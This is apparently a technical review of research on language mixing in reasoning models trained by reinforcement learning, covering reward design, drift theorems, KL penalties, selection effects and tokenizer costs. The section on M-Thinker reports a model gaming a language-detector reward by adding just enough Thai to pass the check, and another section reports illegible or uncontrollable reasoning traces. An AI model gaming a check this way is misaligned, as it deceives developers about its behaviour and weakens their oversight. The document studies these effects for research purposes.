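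Because the reward is a proportion, a single foreign word barely lowers it. In a Chinese trace of 500 words, one English word lowers the reward by 0.002, while an English paragraph of 100 words lowers it by 0.2. Training with this reward would therefore tend to remove long passages first. This may help explain the odd result on MATH500, where R1-Zero switched rarely but for long passages, while R1 often inserted just a word or two. However, R1 also went through two rounds of fine-tuning, which could have had the same effect.

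In an ablation, DeepSeek-AI compared training with and without the language reward. The reward lowered performance slightly, but the company kept it because people prefer readable traces. The paper's main text gives no figure for the loss. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the version published in *Nature*, reports scores of 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero and 79.8 per cent for R1 on a mathematics test, but these don't show the size of the loss because the two models differ in much more than the language reward. The summary also lists occasional language mixing among R1's remaining limitations.

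A loss of any size might mean that being free to mix languages helped the model, or only that the two rewards compete. In the table, the wrong answer C gets an advantage of −0.78 instead of the −1 it would get without the language reward, so training discourages a wrong answer less if it is in good English.

### Three theorems about drift

Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University give the permission argument a mathematical form in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026). They compare a model, π, with the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, *P*. Drift is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model, averaged over questions:

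$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x) \log \frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if it assigns very low probability to text that people write fairly often.

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

- Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward sets no upper limit on drift. They represent such training as any series of versions of a model in which the expected reward never falls, and show that the last version can be as far from human language as one likes.
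- Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit. If each version fits the examples at least as well as the one before, drift stays below a fixed value that depends on the examples and the starting model.
- Limiting drift limits reward. For any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher maximum expected reward.

The proofs assume that every possible text has some probability, however small, for people, in training data and under models. In discussing the first theorem, Sullivan and Koller write that outcome-only rewards provide a setting for drift but do not cause it. They also cite evidence that points against drift from *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, which proposes that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

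The theorems are about drift, which differs from unreadability, so they are less relevant to language mixing. A model that answers each question with one fixed, fluent, correct trace has infinite drift, because it gives zero probability to the many other ways people would write the solution. The proof of the first theorem relies on the same effect, using a model that gradually puts all its probability on a single trace per question. Sullivan and Koller pick the trace that people would be least likely to write, but the proof would work equally well with the most natural one.

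The measure can also treat heavy mixing mildly. Suppose that people use an English word at some point in a Chinese solution 1 per cent of the time, and a model does so 50 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the drift at that point is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose people use two Chinese phrases equally often, but another model uses the second only one time in a million. Its drift at that point is 6.2, nearly ten times as much, although a reader would notice nothing wrong.

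The third theorem seems to imply that a developer must give up some accuracy to keep traces readable. But a model can satisfy it through its answers alone. Suppose that people get a certain question right 60 per cent of the time. A model is right with probability *p*, and before each right or wrong answer it writes the kinds of traces that people write before that answer, in the same proportions. Its drift then depends only on *p*:

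$$\text{LD} = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{p} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

This is 0.31 at 90 per cent accuracy, 1.18 at 99 per cent and 2.09 at 99.9 per cent, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Yet a person could have written every trace, and the model differs from people only in making fewer mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can happen entirely in the answers, but argue that it still counts as drift. Their example is a problem so hard that people usually get it wrong. If a model's traces still resembled people's, it would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so the words in the trace must have changed meaning. This argument does not cover a model that learns to write the rare correct human solutions, which they assume have some probability.

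Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing counts as drift, so the theorems may not apply to it. Even if they do, the limit on fine-tuning would not prevent mixing, because the limit depends on the examples. A model that learned from traces with mixed languages could mix languages as often as those traces do without coming near the limit.

### Thirty training runs

In the same paper, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and five times by fine-tuning on worked solutions, for a total of 30 runs.

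They measured legibility because computing drift directly would require the full distribution of human language, which nobody has. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trace's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last two columns below give the area under the curve of the difference in legibility, where a negative number means that reinforcement learning produced the less legible traces.

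| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to differences in how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but as a base model it kept writing after its answer and made up further questions. They estimate that about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of solving the problems, and Sullivan and Koller propose that new linguistic habits arise as a side effect of that search.

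This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on evidence from three models, which also differ in other ways. The measure of legibility also partly depends on how early results appear in a trace. In one of the paper's examples, about DVD sales, the fine-tuned Llama starts multiplying at once, while the version trained by reinforcement learning first lists the numbers of customers. Someone who sees only the first half of the second trace has fewer results to work from, although its English is clear. Other examples show real damage, such as a trace in which the price of grooming a dog appears as the cost of the dog.

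The prompts and all the example traces in the paper are in English, so the experiment is not evidence that an outcome-only reward produces language mixing. It does illustrate how traces can change when training doesn't constrain them. Sullivan and Koller had different runs of the same model read one another's traces. For both Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by reinforcement learning followed each other's traces less well than the fine-tuned runs did (differences of −0.17 and −0.09). They conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, which is what we would expect if the reward allowed traces to change but didn't favor any particular change.

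### Adding the language to the reward

Languages do not seem to drift this way. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also specified the language. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 43,000 mathematical traces in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. They then trained copies of this model by reinforcement learning on almost 17,000 problems in the same six languages.

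One copy earned a reward only for right answers. The other also earned a reward for language, in two successive phases. If *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ℓ* is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the response keeps to the target language, the three rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = C \qquad R_{\text{additive}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

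The team tested the models on 70 competition problems, with 16 responses to each. The results below are averages over the five non-English languages.

| Model | Right answers | Traces in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 76.2% | 39.8% |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% |
| Then rewarded for correctness alone | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% |

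This comparison is the best evidence that the missing reward matters, because the two trained copies were almost equally accurate but only one kept the language of the question. It also suggests that a reward for using one language need not noticeably reduce accuracy, at least for this model and these problems.

But the lack of a penalty for reasoning in English only partly explains the result. The model started with 99.4 per cent of its traces in the requested language, and without some advantage to English it would have stayed near that level. It moved to English instead, perhaps because English traces reached an answer more often. After the fine-tuning, 21.1 per cent of the responses in other languages got stuck in a loop or ran out of space, compared with 3.2 per cent in English.

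Alternatively, the training may have undone the fine-tuning and restored the model's earlier behaviour. This could explain the results for Spanish, French and Arabic, since the released Qwen3-4B already reasoned about such problems in English. It doesn't explain the result for Russian, because the released model kept to Russian in 99.2 per cent of its responses. After training on correctness alone, the model produced a correct and complete solution in Russian for only 7.1 per cent of the problems, even with 16 attempts at each. For Chinese, the figure was still 70.0 per cent. The reward was the same for every language, so something else must have caused the difference.

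The comparison has some weaknesses. Li, Li and colleagues trained each copy only once, and in the gated phase they halved the maximum response length and doubled the batch size. They argue that such differences could not produce a gap of 91 percentage points. The additive phase is a closer match because it used the same settings as the training on correctness alone, although the team tested it after 200 steps rather than 700. It also kept the model in the requested language. After those 200 steps, the model solved 83.4 per cent of the problems in that language within 16 attempts, compared with 15.4 per cent for the copy without a language reward.

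A bigger limitation for explaining mixing is that a trace passed the language test if at least half of its sentences were in the requested language. The experiment therefore shows how a model came to reason mainly in English, but not how often it switched languages within a trace.

The team replaced the additive reward with a gated one, which gives wrong answers nothing, because the model could get part of the additive reward without solving anything. A wrong answer in perfect Arabic received 0.3. In the recorded steps, wrong answers received between 44 and 82 per cent of all the reward, with an early peak of 92 per cent. DeepSeek-AI's language reward also goes to wrong answers.

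Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, made a similar comparison using GRPO. They counted a response as successful only if the answer was right and both the trace and the answer were in the language of the question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, MMATH in ten languages and PolyMath in eighteen:

| Test | Before training | GRPO without a language reward | GRPO with a language reward |
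|---|---|---|---|
| MMATH, all languages | 6.0% | 3.3% | 26.3% |
| MMATH, Chinese | 21.0% | 0.7% | 24.7% |
| PolyMath, all languages | 12.7% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| PolyMath, Chinese | 15.3% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| PolyMath, German | 15.3% | 16.6% | 17.2% |
| PolyMath, Thai | 12.7% | 1.4% | 11.2% |

Before training, the model already answered 23.8 per cent of MMATH questions correctly when scored without regard to language. Most of the improvement from the language reward therefore came from using the right language rather than from solving more problems.

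The PolyMath results show that a model can keep reasoning in a language even when the reward doesn't depend on language. Without a language reward, success in German rose slightly, while success in Thai fell almost to zero. The Thai drop could reflect lower accuracy as well as a change of language. Reasoning in Chinese persisted on PolyMath but not on MMATH, so the outcome also depends on the questions or how they are presented. None of these cases had a language reward, so its absence cannot explain the differences between them.

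### The penalty for leaving the starting model

GRPO usually penalizes a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which can also keep it from switching languages. Neither Li, Li and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues used this penalty, which may be one reason their models changed language so completely.

At each point in the trace, the penalty compares the probabilities that the model and its reference give to each token *t*:

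$$D = \sum_t \pi(t) \log \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)}$$

Training subtracts *D*, multiplied by a weight β, from what the model gains through its advantages. Suppose that at some point in a Chinese solution the reference copy uses an English word 1 per cent of the time, and training has raised this to 50 per cent. Then

$$D = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

Over a trace with 20 such points, the total is about 32. With β at 0.1, the model would lose 3.2, far more than the advantage of about 1 that a right answer typically gets, so English would persist only if it were extremely useful. With β at 0.001, as in DeepSeek-AI's training, the model would lose 0.03, which even a slight benefit could outweigh.

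DeepSeek-AI weakened the penalty further by replacing the reference copy every 400 steps, which divided R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps into 26 periods. Suppose that the English word's probability doubles in each of six periods, rising from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 per cent. *D* would reach 2.3 if measured from the original model, but would never exceed about 0.21 if measured from the latest reference. A penalty with a moving reference therefore allows a large change in language if the change is gradual.

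Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift is large when a model stops writing things that people write. The penalty runs in the opposite direction and is large when the model starts writing things that its reference copy seldom wrote, which makes it better suited to keeping out foreign words. However, the penalty is not tied to any particular language, so if the reference copy already mixes languages, it helps to preserve the mixing.

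All this follows from the formula, but the experiments above do not test it. Their training runs had no penalty, so they cannot show how strong a penalty would need to be to keep a model reasoning in Russian.

### Illegible text and ignored instructions

If training ignores whether a trace can be read, the trace should have other problems besides language switching. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found passages that look like nonsense inside otherwise valid traces from leading models. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing those passages considerably lowered the models' performance. This suggests that the passages helped the models and weren't there only because no reward discouraged them. But the removal itself may have caused some of the drop, because the models had to continue from traces with gaps they would not normally have written.

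Models also have little control over their traces when users ask for something specific. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests in which 13 models were told, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The leading models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. The related paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, found that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning than in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time on tasks such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

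Reinforcement learning seems to make models less likely to follow instructions about their reasoning. During the training of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, compliance fell to less than a tenth of its original rate. OpenAI says it does not yet know why control over the trace is so low. One possible reason is that an outcome-only reward gives a model no credit for following such instructions, so the model may lose the ability. Longer traces could be another reason, since models also complied less when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning often lengthens traces.

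Whereas OpenAI describes instructions that are not about language, Li, Li and colleagues gave their models problems in English and asked for the reasoning in another language. The model followed a request for Russian 94.2 per cent of the time after multilingual fine-tuning, but 9.2 per cent of the time after the reinforcement learning that rewarded both correctness and language. During that training, the problem and the instruction had always been in the same language, so the model could earn the full reward by reasoning in the problem's language and ignoring the instruction. When the problem was in Russian, all of the model's traces were in Russian.

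## Selection of whatever text leads to right answers

Li, Li and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, and it shifted into English even though the reward did not depend on language. The selection account attributes the direction of this shift to accuracy. If traces that contain some English (or some Chinese) end in right answers more often than traces without it, training reinforces the foreign text along with everything else in the successful responses.

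A small calculation makes the claim exact. Suppose that a model mixes languages in a share *p* of its responses to a question, and that mixed and monolingual responses earn different average rewards. Training then pushes the log-odds of mixing, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), upwards in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{mixed}} - r_{\text{mono}})$$

The push is zero if the two kinds of response do equally well, and close to zero if the model almost never mixes languages. Selection can therefore make language mixing more common only if the model already does it.

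The formula does not depend on why the mixed responses score better. Li and colleagues describe mixing as a strategy that helps the model reason, which is one possible explanation. The foreign words could also appear mainly in responses that are better for some other reason, and training would strengthen them just as much.

### One training run at seven points

Li and colleagues looked for selection in Tina-Open-RS1, the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 that other researchers had trained further with GRPO. They gave English problems from MATH500 to *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in that training, and scored the mixed and monolingual responses separately. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

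| Training step | Responses that mix | Score, mixed | Score, monolingual | Push towards mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.029 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 | 0.062 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 | 0.047 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 | −0.007 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | no responses | 0 |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | no responses | 0 |

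At step 0, the average score is 0.25 × 0.438 + 0.75 × 0.281 = 0.320. Mixed responses score 0.118 above this average and monolingual ones 0.039 below it, so GRPO would make mixing more likely. By step 400, the model mixed languages in about two-thirds of its responses.

Li and colleagues conclude that mixing increases progressively and that mixed responses consistently score higher, but their figures show exceptions to both. Mixing became less common between steps 400 and 600, although training favoured more of it. At step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher, yet at step 1,800 none remained.

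The samples are small enough to produce such irregularities. Every share in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. But with 64, some responses must have earned half marks, because an average score of 0.281 over 48 responses totals 13.5. If answers were marked only right or wrong, the smallest sample that fits is 128 responses per checkpoint.

On that second reading, 11 of the 18 monolingual responses at step 1,200 were right. At the success rate of the mixed responses, it would have been 10. The reversal therefore amounts to one answer, and it is no evidence that mixing had stopped paying. The lead at step 0 is not secure either, at 14 right answers out of 32 against 27 out of 96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The gap at step 600, 49 out of 74 against 22 out of 54, is much harder to put down to luck. (Both estimates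 treat the responses as independent, which several attempts at the same problem are not.)

These averages also pool responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares only responses to the same one. Suppose that mixed and monolingual responses both succeed 80 per cent of the time on an easy problem and 10 per cent of the time on a hard one. If three-quarters of the mixed responses but only a quarter of the monolingual ones are to the easy problem, their pooled scores will be 0.625 and 0.275, even though GRPO would favour neither kind on either problem. Pooling could instead hide part of the advantage of mixing if Tina, like other models, mixes more on harder problems.

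Even if the advantage was real, most of the model's improvement came from better reasoning within each style rather than from changing style. Its average score rose from 0.320 to 0.688. If each style had kept its original score and the model had only moved from one to the other, the average would have reached 0.438, about a third of the actual gain. Monolingual responses alone improved from 0.281 to 0.611 by step 1,200.

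The amount of mixing is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Two larger models distilled from R1 switched languages on none of the 500 English problems, while Tina's starting point did so in a quarter of its responses and its final version in all of them. Tina's smaller size may contribute to the gap, and so may the decoding method. The earlier counts used greedy decoding, which the checkpoint test could not have used because it needed varied responses. Neither difference makes a rate of 100 per cent easy to believe. The paper gives no examples of Tina's mixed text, so it is unclear whether these responses contained a stray Chinese character or whole paragraphs.

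### Blocking the switches

To find out whether language mixing helps the model reach correct answers or only occurs alongside them, researchers have to prevent it and measure the change in accuracy. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview through *constrained decoding*. When the model reasoned about a Chinese question, they blocked all English words, so it had to continue in Chinese.

On the Chinese MATH500 problems, blocking the model from using English lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6 to 85.0 per cent (*p* = 0.0017). That is a net loss of about 28 of the 500 problems, or about 7 per cent of the roughly 387 on which the model normally mixed languages. For most problems, being able to use English made no difference to the result.

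Some of that loss may come from the blocking itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When the model is about to write "undefined", the block forces it to use a less likely word and then continue from text it would seldom have written. Forbidding some common Chinese words might lower accuracy too, but that would not show that those words were a reasoning strategy.

However, the same method raised accuracy on the 118 fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, so blocking English doesn't always lower accuracy. Together, the two results fit selection reasonably well, because a habit that helped on average over the training problems would persist on problems where it doesn't help. They would also fit a habit that training never selected and that happens to help on one test and hurt on the other.

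Li and colleagues also tested single switches. At one position in a trace, they either prevented a switch the model was about to make or forced one where the model could have continued in either language, and then let the model finish the trace. They labelled 2,670 positions this way for the examination problems. The switch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14 per cent of cases, turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10 per cent, and did not affect whether the answer was right in 76 per cent.

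These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. Changing one word altered the result in almost a quarter of cases, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Swapping one Chinese word for another might do the same, because the text that greedy decoding produces next depends on the new word. It is also odd that helpful switches outnumber harmful ones on the same problems where blocking all switches improved accuracy.

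Li and colleagues make their strongest claim about a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's hidden states and predicts whether a language switch will help. They used it to suppress switches that looked harmful and force ones that looked beneficial. In one case, this replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with the English one. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the examination problems, averaged over five random splits of the data.

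Each division kept a fifth of the problems for testing, about 24 for the examination, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra problem solved per test. The paper also scores the probe's decisions, with +1 for a good intervention and −1 for a bad one. The average on the examination problems was 0.00014, or practically zero. If the probe's good and bad decisions cancelled out, better-placed switches can hardly explain the improvement.

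### A better language or a better mixture

Wang and colleagues used blocking for the opposite purpose, to make models reason in a different language from the question. They gave knights-and-knaves puzzles to three distilled versions of R1 and restricted the reasoning trace, but not the answer, to one script or a chosen combination of scripts.

Models solved considerably more Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles when they reasoned in Latin letters or Chinese characters. On Hindi puzzles, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent in relative terms. A 115 per cent gain would take a model from solving 30 per cent of puzzles to about 65 per cent. Accuracy was lowest when models reasoned in the script of the question. Any harm from blocking cannot explain the gains, which occurred despite it, but it may have made the native scripts look worse than they are.

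The result shows a difference that training can select for. If traces with more English answer a Hindi question correctly more often than traces with less, training should increase the English. But the experiment shows an advantage for using a different language, not for mixing languages. When Wang and colleagues allowed both Latin and Chinese script, the models did no better than with one of them alone. They did worse when the script of the question was also allowed.

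If training selects for a better language, traces should end up entirely in that language, with mixing as a stage on the way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report such an outcome in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They first fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B-Base on reasoning in several languages, then trained it with a reward for correctness alone. On Thai competition problems, the share of reasoning steps in Thai fell from 89.6 to 0.2 per cent, and accuracy rose from 22.2 to 31.5 per cent.

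The model could improve this much without switching to English. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained another copy to reason in the language of the question, starting from traces with 30 per cent of their lines in that language and gradually raising the required share. Over five languages, it solved 33 per cent of the problems, the same as the copy that had switched to English. With a model twice the size, the copy trained to reason in the question's language solved 38 per cent and the English-reasoning copy 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning may therefore lead models to use English because they reason better in it at the start of training, even where they could have learned to reason almost as well in another language.

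Language mixing can be more than a passing stage of training only if each language is better at some things. *x1* offers limited evidence of this. In a set of grade-school problems, there were some that Qwen3-4B solved when it reasoned in another language but not when it reasoned in English. These made up roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the set, depending on the language. Part of this must be luck, since two attempts in English would also sometimes give different results.

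*x1* then selected traces by hand, comparing an English trace with one in another language for each training problem, keeping the one that gave the better answer, and discarding ties. Fine-tuning on the selected traces raised accuracy on the grade-school problems by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B, 0.45 points for Qwen3-32B, and 11.8 points for a Llama-based model distilled from R1. The method chose among whole traces, each with one intended language, and mixing within traces did not increase overall. A model can thus learn to pick the more successful language for a problem without learning to switch languages partway through a trace.

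Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, suggest that reinforcement learning carries over so well between languages partly because models reason in a language other than the question's. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B on translations of the same grade-school problems and tested them in ten languages. The copy trained on German problems averaged 71.5 per cent, and the one trained on English problems averaged 62.7. Being free to switch from German to English could have contributed to the German-trained copy's higher score. But that copy also did better on English questions, 91.0 per cent against 85.8, where reasoning in English involves no switch, so something else about the training must have helped.

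However, according to Wang and colleagues, *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logical reasoning tasks. If that holds within groups of responses to the same question, GRPO should have reduced mixing in the *Logic-RL* model. Li and colleagues object that the result comes from a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles. The objection is fair, but their own checkpoint data comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a single set of mathematics problems.

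The pooling that complicates Tina's scores may also affect the comparison in *Logic-RL*. If harder puzzles lead to both more language mixing and more wrong answers, mixed responses could look worse even if mixing does no harm.

### A language that accompanies right answers

Selection can also strengthen a language that contributes nothing to the reasoning. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they chose what to pair with each language.

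The researchers put one of two labels, A or B, in front of multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it on about 2,000 examples. For questions labeled A, examples with English reasoning ended in the right answer, and those with Chinese reasoning ended in a refusal. For questions labeled B, this was reversed. The model produced the Chinese traces by translating its own English reasoning. To turn an answer into a refusal, the researchers replaced only the final answer. English reasoning about a B question was therefore as good as Chinese reasoning, but it was followed by a refusal.

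They then applied GRPO to B questions alone, with a reward for the right answer and none for any language. The results are averages over three runs:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| B questions: traces in Chinese | 42% | 97% |
| B questions: right answers | 38% | 87% |
| A questions: traces in Chinese | 40% | 95% |
| A questions: right answers | 55% | 11% |

The share of the model's traces in Chinese rose from 42 to 97 per cent, although the reward included no term for language. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 88 per cent of the B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and refused 98 per cent of them when it reasoned in English. At those rates, the shift to Chinese would raise its accuracy on B questions from about 37 per cent (0.42 × 88) to about 85 per cent. Both figures are close to the actual ones, so choosing the more successful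 style accounts for nearly the whole improvement, unlike in Tina's run.

Names worked as well as languages. In their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues had models begin each response as either "Alice" or "Bob", and tied the names to right answers and refusals as they had the languages. After training on one label, the model almost always answered under the name tied to right answers for that label. There is no reason to think that calling itself Alice helps a model answer multiple-choice questions.

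The penalty for diverging from the starting model did not prevent the change of language, although its weight was 0.04, forty times the value in DeepSeek-AI's training. A single decision at the start of a trace can set its language. Moving that decision from 42 to 97 per cent Chinese gives a divergence of about 0.72, which is a penalty of only 0.03 after weighting. Frequent switches within a trace would incur a larger penalty, so this experiment mainly concerns a change of language for the whole trace.

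Barzdukas and colleagues classified each trace by its first few letters or characters, which would miss any later switch. They also made the association between language and success far stronger than it is likely to be in ordinary training data. At the start, the push towards Chinese on B questions was about 0.21 by the formula above, seven times the push towards language mixing at Tina's first checkpoint.

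A weaker association between language mixing and right answers could still arise by accident. If a teacher's mixed traces also contain more careful checking, a student trained on them learns both habits, and rewards for right answers then strengthen both. In QwQ-32B-Preview's English trace about Trinkets, the only Chinese sentence confirmed the result. If confirming results raises accuracy and the model sometimes does it in Chinese, mixed responses will score better on average, even though confirming in English would have worked just as well. Tina is derived from R1, so its mixing may have arisen this way, but the effects of the two habits can't be separated using the scores at its checkpoints.

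The model began to reason in Chinese on A questions too, although it received no training on them at this stage, and its accuracy on them collapsed. A language preference that training selected on one kind of problem spread to another kind, where it hurt accuracy. QwQ-32B-Preview's use of English on Chinese examination questions may be a mild case of the same effect.

### Takeover without an advantage

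A style can spread without any link to success. When a model writes a small group of responses, the mixed ones will sometimes happen to do better than the others and sometimes worse, and each update moves the share of mixing slightly up or down. If these movements average zero and continue until only one style is left, the chance that mixing survives equals its starting share. For Tina, that chance would be 25 per cent, so it is unremarkable on its own that a single run ended with only mixed responses. The scores are evidence against pure chance, because mixed responses led at each of the first four checkpoints, twice by a wide margin.

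Barzdukas and colleagues prove that there is also a systematic effect, in a simplified model of training. Each style *i* has a fixed average reward *r* and a share *w* of the responses, which depends on an adjustable number η. Training changes that number at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all styles. If two styles are equally good and a third is worse, the two good ones are both above average and both gain. The factor *w* makes the commoner one gain faster, so its lead over the other keeps growing.

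Take a model that mixes languages in 40 per cent of its responses, writes in one language in 30 per cent, and gets stuck in the remaining 30 per cent. Mixed and monolingual responses succeed equally often, and stuck ones always fail. Following the equation gives these shares at three successive points:

| | Start | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 40% | 62% | 90% |
| Monolingual | 30% | 34% | 10% |
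| Stuck | 30% | 4% | under 0.1% |

At first, monolingual responses also become more common, because training mainly removes the failures. They later become less common, even though they are just as good. Barzdukas and colleagues do not settle how far this process goes. In their equation, the changes in η across all styles add up to zero, so the most common of the best styles eventually displaces the rest, though more and more slowly. The effect also depends on how training updates the model. With a variant called natural gradient ascent, the ratio between equally good styles stays the same.

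This cannot be how mixing began to spread in Tina, where three-quarters of the responses were monolingual at the start. With equal scores, monolingual responses would have become more common under the equation, unless they fell into several distinct styles, each rarer than mixing. Mixing needed some advantage or luck to become the majority, which it was from step 400 onwards. Its lead could then have grown because mixed responses were already more common. That would help explain why the last monolingual responses disappeared after step 1,200, even though they were scoring no worse than the mixed ones.

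### Mixed text that passes a language detector

If training selects whatever earns the most reward, a reward for keeping to one language should remove only the mixing that the language detector can recognise. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a clear case of this when they reproduced M-Thinker, a training method that combines several rewards. The model earns one reward when an automatic detector identifies its response as being in the language of the question. Another reward comes from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, which scores how well the reasoning aligns across languages.

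When asked in Thai about the reciprocals of odd numbers below 2010, the resulting model wrote a trace that switched between Thai, English and Chinese within single sentences, with a few words of Korean. Its answer, 202, was correct. The detector, a widely used program called langdetect, rated the response more than 99.99 per cent likely to be Thai. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to include just enough Thai to pass the detector's check while relying on its stronger English and Chinese to pass the judge's.

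The judge seems to have been essential. Another copy, trained with a language reward based on the same kind of whole-response detection but with no judge scoring its reasoning, kept about 90 per cent or more of its steps in the language of the question. So the mixed text probably arose partly because it earned a reward that most reasoning models never receive, and not only because it led to more right answers.

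The accuracy results do not show whether mixing also helped with the answers. The smaller M-Thinker model solved 35 per cent of competition problems, averaged over five languages, compared with 33 per cent for the copy that had moved into English and 27 per cent for the one with the plain language reward. The larger M-Thinker model solved 39 per cent, and its English-reasoning counterpart solved 40 per cent. The judge's feedback may have improved the reasoning in ways unrelated to language.

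Wang, Liu and colleagues made this harder in their own method by checking every line of the trace instead of the response as a whole. A model could in principle still have evaded the check by packing its English into one very long line and writing the others in Thai. Lines did become longer in most languages, but when the researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to examine the longest line of each response, they found mixed languages in fewer than 2 per cent of them.

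## The token cost of different scripts

Mixed-language traces might also become more common during training because they are shorter, not because they are more often correct. Some people speculated along these lines in January 2025. If one language needs fewer tokens for a step, a model that writes thousands of tokens per problem could save some by switching to it.

Differences in token count between scripts can explain language switching only if three conditions hold: text in one script takes fewer tokens than the same content in another, training favours responses with fewer tokens, and models switch at the points where switching saves tokens.

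### How a tokenizer sets the cost of a language

Most current tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*. Computers store text as bytes, usually one for an English letter and three for a Chinese character, and the vocabulary starts with one token for each possible byte. A program then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and adds the combined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the". In Chinese text, the bytes of a common character merge into one token, and common characters then merge into words.

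A language therefore takes fewer tokens to write if the sample contained a lot of it. A character that was rare in the sample may never get its own token. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*, note that the single Chinese character for "cat" can take three tokens. Chinese text can use many tokens even when it takes up little space on the page.

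Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, show how much a developer can change the number of tokens a language needs. They built their tokenizer using 30 million characters of sample text for each of 22 Indian languages, 120 million for English and 10 million for each major world language. They also stopped it from splitting Indian vowel signs from their letters. For the same sentences, it needed 27 per cent as many tokens as GPT-4o's in Odia and 14 per cent as many in Santali, but 6 per cent more in Chinese and 19 per cent more in German.

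When a tokenizer's vocabulary size is fixed, reducing the tokens needed for one language increases the number needed for others. Arimbur and colleagues tripled the sample text for 44 languages in which a later version of their tokenizer still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's. The new version overtook GPT-4o's tokenizer in 33 languages but fell behind it in eight others, including Korean and Polish, and it needed slightly more tokens for English than before.

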